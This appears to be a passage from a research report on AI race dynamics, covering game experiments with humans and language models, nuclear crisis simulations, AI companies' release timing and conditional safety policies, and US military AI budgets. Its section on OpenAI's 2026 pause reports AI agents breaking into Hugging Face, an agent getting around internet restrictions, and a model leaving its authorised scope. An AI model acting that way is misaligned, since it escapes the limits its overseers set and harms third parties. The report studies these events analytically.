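Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would be Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no clear difference. From the second round onwards, players were Unsafe 56.4% of the time when the maximum was 90% and 55.8% when it was 60%, a gap of about 0.03 standard deviations. A player who won after being Unsafe 56% of the time had a one in two chance of losing everything at the 90% maximum and a one in three chance at the 60% maximum.

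The payoffs may explain this. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% lowers the expected payoff of playing Unsafe for a single round against a Safe rival only from 103 to 99, so the incentive to get slightly ahead barely changes.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Players in the new group were Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others. At a 10% risk, two players who are always Unsafe can expect 61 each, so they have no shared reason to hold back. But the groups aren't closely comparable, because 69% of the new group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference in Unsafe play is no longer statistically significant after accounting for players' backgrounds and for their having played in pairs.

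Players' general attitude to risk didn't help predict their choices either. Before the race, they had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a risky one, and those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to be Unsafe.

The more interesting findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after the predictions had failed, so they are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest is that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%.

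This estimate depends on the method. When the analysis accounted for each pair's general level of recklessness, the comparable estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). This test may be too strict, since partners could have become reckless by copying each other in the early rounds.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

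This is probably the most direct experimental evidence for the claim that rivals match each other. However, an Unsafe choice brought more speed, pay and danger together, so the experiment can't show whether players were matching their rivals' speed, pay or danger. A state that prepares its computers and permits in advance gains speed without taking the same risk. The players also had only a few pounds at stake, and their setbacks harmed nobody else.

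With its main settings, the evolutionary model of this experiment predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%, but people played Unsafe 56% of the time in both cases. Fernández Domingos and Han got a much better fit by adding more random behaviour to the model. Exact thresholds for when safe behaviour takes over, like those in Han's earlier theoretical work, are therefore unlikely to hold for real people.

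### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves. The table shows six of them alongside the human players:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
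| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing in particular |
| Humans | 56% | The rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | The maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | The maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it seems to have got there differently, because its next move was hard to predict from its rival's last one. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people played much the same way at 60% risk as at 90%. Pham and colleagues grouped similar ways of playing and found that about 87% of the players' records fell into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano used just three of them in 95% of its races.

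When the instructions described the company's executive as most risk-seeking rather than most cautious, the models given this test played Unsafe more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points. The gap between the safest and least safe models in the table is 66 points. If a defence ministry used such a model for advice, its choice of instructions could matter about as much as its choice of supplier.

In races with three to five players, recklessness did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The trials were small, and adding players also changed the payoffs, so these results are weak evidence about whether a crowded race is more dangerous.

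A model may also give a sensible-looking answer without following what is happening in the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and the effect of a move on that state only 22% of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices also ranged from 0% to about 33% when they described the same race in different settings.

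They did not run this audit on the seven newer models. Those models may keep count much better, but that can't be assumed. If a model miscounts who is ahead, its choices can't show how it responds to being ahead.

### Crisis simulations since 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same language model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, including trade deals, disarmament and nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date.

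Whichever model was used, military capacity rose in every scenario, even the one that began without a conflict. In one case GPT-3.5 expanded its forces and launched a full nuclear attack, citing a neighbour's new nuclear weapons. In human terms this would be a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects the enemy to be stronger later.

Rivera and colleagues describe the build-up as an arms-race dynamic, but a rising average doesn't show that the countries were responding to each other. The researchers suspect that the models tended to equate military spending with security. If so, each country might have armed just as fast even if its neighbours had not.

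Later simulations have used newer models and let them bluff and remember what their rivals did. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

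All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to imitate an accident. The opponent could not tell that the attack was unintended.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under time limits. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against other models. With a deadline it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

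These deadlines are the closest the simulations come to testing readiness. A state that expects its rival's AI to be ready next month may feel this is its last chance to act. But readiness determines how soon each side can act during a crisis, while a deadline limits how long the crisis can last. Two sides could have plenty of time to negotiate and still both be able to attack immediately.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models to choose between fixed options in 151 scenarios. They varied the countries and wording in each scenario, put every version to each model five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Threats were more common, and the combined rate of threats and use ranged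 from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models did not generally favour arming, and every model advised countries against pursuing nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. They were more divided on arms control, where GLM refused to cooperate in 72% of its answers and ERNIE in 41%. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the arms control questions and let the models reject the listed options, 14 of the 24 responses proposed conditional cooperation instead. A player in a trust dilemma would want roughly the same thing, but could not choose it in a game that offers only "cooperate" or "refuse".

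A model often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that a second answer might be completely different.

Nuclear use was rare for most of Rivera's models and common for Payne's. The format of the simulations probably explains much of this difference, so it doesn't show that models have become more warlike since 2024. Payne started his models in a nuclear crisis and gave them many nuclear options, while some of Rivera's countries started at peace. The models in Jensen's study are roughly as recent as Payne's, and they almost never chose nuclear use when they had only one decision to make. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running the newer models through Rivera's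 2024 simulation.

There is little human data to compare the models with. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions. They cite an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that the cause of escalation by AI models is still unknown. Until researchers know the cause, they can't tell whether a model would behave the same way in a real command post as in a game.

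### What wargames add

Strategy games can include details that a £2 experiment leaves out, such as politics and technical surprises, but they usually produce less quantitative evidence. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, participants explore how advanced AI might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. Their judgement is useful, but it can't show how often readiness would lead to a race. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players may learn what it was designed to teach.

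*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), recommends wargaming more scenarios and evaluating the potential of new operating concepts, as well as new systems, to cause escalation. Permanent readiness is an operating concept. A wargame that gives one side a better AI can't show what happens when both sides have the same AI and one can use it sooner.

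CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* looks at crises between nuclear powers that use AI. It concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once the two states are fighting below the nuclear threshold. If gaps in intelligence about a rival's readiness have the same effect, hiding readiness might do little harm in peacetime but a lot once fighting starts.

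### An experiment on readiness itself

A direct test would give every player an equally good AI system and vary only how long deployment takes. Each player might run a defence ministry and need two rounds to deploy after giving the order. Half of the players, chosen at random, would face a rival that needs three rounds, and the other half would face one that needs none. Everyone would know both delays and would learn of a rival's order one round after it was given.

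A player can wait for a slower rival's order to deploy, respond and still deploy no later than the rival, but a ready rival's order comes too late for that. Before the game starts, each player could pay to cut its own delay to zero. If players match a rival's readiness because they lose warning time, more of them should pay when the rival is ready.

Because a lottery determines the rival's readiness, players can't infer the rival's intentions from it. In another group, rivals could choose their own delay. If players matched their rivals more often in that group, it would suggest that they treated readiness as a sign of hostility. A further group could receive the same offer with no rival at all. If 40% of players paid when alone and 40% paid against a ready rival, players would want readiness but would not be matching their rivals.

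The game could test whether matching turns into a race by releasing a new model every few rounds and charging players again to stay ready. It could also sell better models to players who are already ready. Spending that levelled off would suggest limited matching, while spending that kept growing in response to the rival would suggest a race.

Players should also choose how many tests to run before deploying, and this choice should be separate from the deployment delay. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players could go faster only by being Unsafe. In this design, a player could be both fast and careful, so researchers could see whether readiness by itself makes people test less.

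The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If 40% of players paid against a slow rival and 55% against a ready one, about 170 players in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of about 340 matches the number who completed Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Each additional group would need about 170 more players.

Language models could help find faults in the rules beforehand, if they first passed a test of keeping track of the game. Recruiting a few dozen military officers and officials would also be worthwhile. That is too few to detect a 15-point difference, but enough to notice if professionals play completely differently from volunteers on Prolific.

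## Do AI developers move faster when a rival's model becomes available?

AI companies react to each other's releases, sometimes within days. But in the best-documented cases, the company that reacted already had a comparable model or was close to finishing one, so the rival's release probably affected the launch date more than the speed of development. This evidence includes internal memos, release dates and written policies, so it applies directly to companies but only by analogy to states.

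### Four releases and what followed

| Release | What a rival did next | Time between them | What the rival already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), 30 November 2022 | Google announced its chatbot, Bard | 68 days | LaMDA, a conversational model it had described in 2021 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | OpenAI released o3-mini | 11 days | o3-mini itself, which it had announced in December 2024 |
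| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 | 23 days | A new flagship model in development |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | Less than a month | A model it had already rated high for cyber capability |

ChatGPT's release had the clearest effect on a rival's pace. Google had a conversational model but had not offered it to the general public as a chatbot. Goldman (2025) recalls that after ChatGPT came out, Google declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search. Google then announced Bard and opened it to the public in March 2023. Briefly's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* reports that Pichai has since admitted that OpenAI released a chatbot first. Google could probably have launched one earlier, so ChatGPT seems to have shortened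 Google's deployment lag.

OpenAI's release of o3-mini on 31 January is weak evidence of an even faster response, because OpenAI had announced the model a month before R1 appeared and had said it would come out around the end of January. A week after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would bring some releases forward. But the full o3 model, which he had said would follow shortly after o3-mini, didn't come out until 16 April.

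OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a code red on 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on AI agents and advertising. Fortune (2025) described advertising as one of several major revenue sources OpenAI had been counting on. The urgency was probably real, since OpenAI was willing to postpone revenue to respond to a rival.

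The memo can't be why OpenAI built GPT-5.2, though, because the model came out only ten days later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reported that a new flagship reasoning model was already in development. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, claimed that its internal models matched or beat Gemini 3, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Slack memo* (2025). His claim is self-interested and second-hand, but it fits the dates.

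GPT-5.2 didn't arrive unusually quickly either. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI introduced new version numbers at intervals of 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. On a date picked at random from that period, there was a 44% chance that OpenAI would introduce a new version within 23 days. The longest interval came before Gemini 3, so Google's success may have sped OpenAI up for months, but five intervals are too few to tell.

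In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, too soon for the announcement to have prompted its training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex had already treated that model as having high cyber capability on 5 February. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. These ratings come from OpenAI's own scale, so it's hard to say when its models matched Mythos, but OpenAI was clearly working on the same capability before Anthropic's announcement.

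Software defenders also responded. Anthropic had let its Project Glasswing partners use Mythos to find and fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. A new model can therefore make defenders hurry to use it, as well as making rivals hurry to build their own.

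### How long a leader stays ahead

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one score. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that was already ahead, so companies overtake each other less often than this suggests. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI ahead for 194 days in a row. GPT-5 also took the lead from an OpenAI model, o3-pro. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leader between companies since GPT-4. If its count runs to autumn 2026, companies have kept the lead for about 12 weeks on average since February 2024.

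The leads are also small. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so seven weeks of progress adds about two points. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it beats the previous top score by any amount, even one within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.3 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, and the uncertainty in each score was several points.

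If each release made rivals work faster, and their releases did the same in return, progress should keep accelerating. Progress did speed up once, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The companies may have sped up because each adopted this technique, rather than in response to each other's releases.

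The top score has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024. This is evidence against a runaway race in results, but companies may still be racing for money and chips. They could be spending far more each year just to keep progress at the same rate.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers can also look for matching by measuring how long followers take to catch up. Most of the figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

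| Who is behind whom | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind the best closed one, on Epoch's index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same comparison | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model behind the best closed one, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model behind the best closed one, on the same index | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
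| Best open-weight model behind the best closed one, on cyber tasks | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, on Epoch's index | Since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The December figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days since a closed model first reached each open model's score. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

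The cyber figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the comparison between countries is from Epoch AI. A follower can evidently be close on general tests but much further behind on a task that matters to armed forces.

The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch's figure is four months if an open model's score only has to be not significantly worse, and six months if it has to be higher. Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

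There is also no obvious trend in how far the major open models were behind the leaders when they came out. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 at 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. If followers were responding more and more strongly to the leaders, these delays should be shrinking steadily.

A steady lag wouldn't show that followers respond to leaders. If a follower is four months behind and both developers improve by 14 points a year, the follower will stay four months behind even if it never looks at the leader's work.

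### Learning from a rival's outputs

Followers may catch up faster because a public model also gives them something to copy. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs access only to the stronger model's outputs, which it can buy like any other customer.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, thinks distillation, or training a model on a rival model's outputs, explains a significant part of China's progress. He cites Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, used thousands of fraudulent accounts to send millions of requests to Claude. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave a similar warning in a memo. Elbaum also argues that China has about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power, compared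 with roughly three-quarters for the United States, which is too little to discover everything by trial and error.

Elbaum concedes that measuring the effect of distillation would be complex. He argues mainly by elimination, but Chinese companies could also have found cheaper training methods, learned from published research or rented computers abroad. He considers such factors insufficient, but he has no estimate of how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation. Even a reliable count of requests to Claude wouldn't provide one, because it wouldn't show how much other models learned from Claude's answers.

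Elbaum's example also makes distillation look cheaper than it is. In 2023 Stanford researchers produced a model that followed instructions well for $600, which he compares with the $82,000 it took to train Meta's Llama. But the $600 paid only for the last step, because the researchers started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained and taught it with answers from an OpenAI model.

Distillation alone doesn't easily explain DeepSeek-R1, which came out 130 days after OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI had hidden those models' raw reasoning from users, so DeepSeek couldn't simply copy it. DeepSeek could still have learned something from the final answers, but knowing that such a model was possible may have helped more.

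Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but it isn't evidence that developers are responding to a rival's military use of AI. A Chinese company that wants to sell a better product has reason to copy Claude whether or not the Pentagon uses it.

How much a model helps rivals depends on where it is available. Outsiders can train on the outputs of a model that is on public sale, but not on those of a copy on a secret military network. A state could therefore keep its AI fully ready for deployment without helping rivals, as long as the developer doesn't sell that version publicly.

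Elbaum wants the Pentagon to negotiate a period of exclusive access before major releases. A recent executive order created a framework for federal access up to 30 days early. That head start would help a ministry that can install a model in a week. But an authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and a ministry that needs that long would gain little, because rivals would have the public version long before it finished.

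### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Companies have also put their reactions to rivals in writing. Anthropic's original safety policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The company dropped this unconditional rule in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

The new policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

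| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
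| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

None of the three covers the situation that worries most people, a careless competitor close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case because, it argues, if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

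Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead may not delay it for long either. Its policy doesn't define a significant lead, but companies have recently held the top of Epoch's index for about 12 weeks at a time. If a safeguard took six months to build and the lead disappeared after 12 weeks, Anthropic could resume with the safeguard less than half finished. A lead in highly capable models might last longer than an ordinary one, since such a model could help build its successor.

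There is a reasonable case for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. A conditional promise that a company keeps may be worth more than an absolute promise that it avoids triggering. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

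OpenAI adopted a different rule in April 2025, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rule soon after OpenAI published it.

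Suppose full safeguards score 100 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. The last condition alone would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to 41. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

In 2026 OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after a security incident, so the clause may change.

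These clauses are good evidence that companies expect rivals to affect their safety decisions, but weaker evidence that rivals have already affected them. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, and it doesn't seem to have announced one.

### What happened when OpenAI stopped

If companies speed up because their rivals do, they might also slow down when a rival stops. OpenAI provided a test of this in August and September 2026.

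In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

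On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and any work in which the models used tools. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Rivals kept releasing models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access. Moonshot and the French company Mistral published the weights of new models around the start of November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. By 3 December, Raschka ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first.

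Releases are a poor measure of what companies were doing in September, so this apparent failure to slow down may be misleading. Google released Argon two days after OpenAI shelved its own model, so it must have prepared Argon long before OpenAI's decision. If a company responded to the pause by working 20% more slowly for 30 days, it would lose six days of work and release its next model about six days late, a delay no outsider could detect.

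The first pause was even less useful as a test. Only ten days passed between OpenAI's announcement and the restart of its largest run, so rivals barely had time to change their plans.

Some rivals did hold work back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. But Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, so it had reason to stop regardless of what OpenAI did. By then, several company leaders were also calling for the industry to pace development, which could have influenced all the companies at once.

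The pause therefore shows that rivals don't stop releasing models within about two months of one company stopping. We can't tell from it whether they trained their next models more slowly. Weekly records of the computing power each company used for training would show this, but companies don't publish them.

### Why states may behave differently

A company has reasons to react quickly to a rival's model that a defence ministry doesn't share. It loses revenue when customers switch to a better chatbot, which they can do the same day. Analysts on a classified network can't move to a Chinese model just because it scores two points higher.

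Companies also know much more than states do about what they are reacting to, because rivals announce their products and anyone can buy access and test them, whereas military readiness is largely hidden. States also have to worry about losing warning time, which companies mostly don't. Companies might therefore react faster than states to small improvements, but less strongly to a few alarming ones.

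States can also respond to a rival's model without building anything. Within a week of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Technology companies objected, and by that weekend 235 of them, including Google and OpenAI, had signed an open letter. The government and the industry reacted to the same release in opposite ways, so the reaction of one is a poor basis for predicting the other's.

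Competition between companies can still affect military readiness through the Pentagon's 30-day rule. Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks and the Pentagon takes 30 days to install each one, it will be installing a model about 60% of the time. A Chinese observer might see this as an accelerating military programme, even if its pace came entirely from American companies competing for customers.

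## Are the United States and China responding to each other's military AI?

Both countries are putting more AI into their armed forces, but there is little public evidence that either is responding to a particular AI system that the other has fielded. American spending plans for 2027 are large enough to suggest that the United States is in an arms race, but Congress had still not passed them in early December 2026, and outsiders don't know how fast China's military AI spending is growing. The evidence is direct (budgets, official statements and dates), but most of it is American.

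### Is the spending abnormal?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre rejected the arms-race label, relying on a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon's 2020 budget contained $5 billion for AI research and development, about 0.7% of the total. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, because they are roughly comparable and each plans its forces with the other in mind. He still rejected the label in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI took about 1% of the defence budget and that the Pentagon's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter.

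A small share of the budget doesn't rule out an arms race, because Wallace's test is about growth. A programme that takes 0.7% of the budget could double three years in a row and still take less than 6%. Wallace also counted all military spending, so two countries could be in an arms race by his measure while spending almost nothing on AI.

American budget figures for fiscal years 2025 to 2027 allow a partial update:

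| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All military research and development | $141.4 billion authorised | Up to $179.1 billion requested | $343.7 billion |
| Drones and defences against them | No comparable total | About $25 billion | Over $74 billion |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) | No comparable total | $225.9 million received | $54.6 billion |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | No separate line | No separate line | $46 billion |

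The research figures come from Cushman, in *Pentagon Budget 2026*, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). There is no 2025 total for autonomous systems because the Pentagon first gave them their own section in its 2026 request, as an official explained in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. That section totaled $13.4 billion across 348 budget lines, with about $12 billion for vehicles.

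The most dramatic and misleading figures are those for DAWG, the office that oversees much of the Pentagon's work on drones. Its request is 242 times what it received in 2026, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's unmanned efforts, so part of the increase comes from regrouping existing work. ExecutiveGov reports that total spending on drones and counter-drone systems would triple, which is a fairer measure and still far above Wallace's threshold.

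Much of this money would not buy AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion drone programme into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defending against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for people and training, and $4.5 billion for the software and testing that let autonomous systems work together. The department calls the programme a multi-year investment, and if the money were spread evenly over five years, it would come to less than $11 billion a year.

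The $46 billion for AI infrastructure has more to do with readiness. It would pay for government-owned computing, including centres next to the regional military commands and smaller units in containers that forces can take into the field. In the earlier example of the defence ministry, missing chips caused most of the delay, which this kind of spending would have avoided. The budget line is new, but the department was already buying AI chips piecemeal.

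Congress had not approved any of these requests by early December. The drone programme and the AI infrastructure are both in a $350 billion package that President Trump wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the package appeared to have hit a dead end. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which makes the package even harder to pass.

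The committees that write the regular defence budget have offered much less. The House committee approved $1 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an additional $3 billion. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what DAWG received in 2026, but it is less than 2% of the request.

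The same uncertainty affects Wallace's test of the whole budget. The full request of $1.45 trillion is about 42% more than in 2026, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1.02 trillion. If Congress passed only the regular part of the request, $1.1 trillion, the increase would be about 8%, or a little under 5% after 3% inflation. Growth in American military spending could therefore be far above Wallace's threshold or within his normal range, depending on whether Congress also passes the package containing the rest of the request.

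Even a 42% rise might not last. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had put items in the package partly because they were one-time increases (Breaking Defense, 2026). Nearly a year after Congress passed the previous package, the department had committed only half of the funds, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

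China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's norm but below the 10% he associated with arms races. The budget figures don't show how much went to AI. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) used contracts from 2020 to estimate that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, about 1% of China's official defence budget and close to the American share at the time.

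An estimate for one year can't show a growth rate. If Chinese spending has since grown by 5% a year, it would be about $2.1 billion in 2026, compared with about $6.1 billion if it has grown by 25% a year. A runaway increase would be easy to hide, because the $4 billion difference is less than 2% of China's official defence budget.

Scharre's conclusion still holds for now, because Wallace's definition of an arms race requires abnormal spending growth on both sides and nobody has shown it in China. But his argument that AI spending is small is getting weaker. The 2027 package contains $48.9 billion specifically for AI, which is 3.4% of the whole defence request, or about 7% if drones are included. If Congress approved all of it, his argument would fail for the United States.

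### What officials say they are responding to

A programme that a government started to counter a named foreign system would be strong evidence of matching, much stronger than a speech about the race with China.

American officials have given various reasons for their recent requests:

| Who and when | What they wanted to fund | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 2025 | The 2026 defence budget | China's "unprecedented military buildup", along with several other threats |
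| Pentagon, April 2026 | $53.6 billion for drones | Lessons from recent conflicts |
| Pentagon, April 2026 | $46 billion for AI infrastructure | Buying separate clusters of chips is inefficient |
| Pentagon, April 2026 | $500 million for the Pace-Setting Projects | Staying ahead of "our adversaries" |
| Senate committee, November 2026 | The 2027 defence bill | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and technological change |

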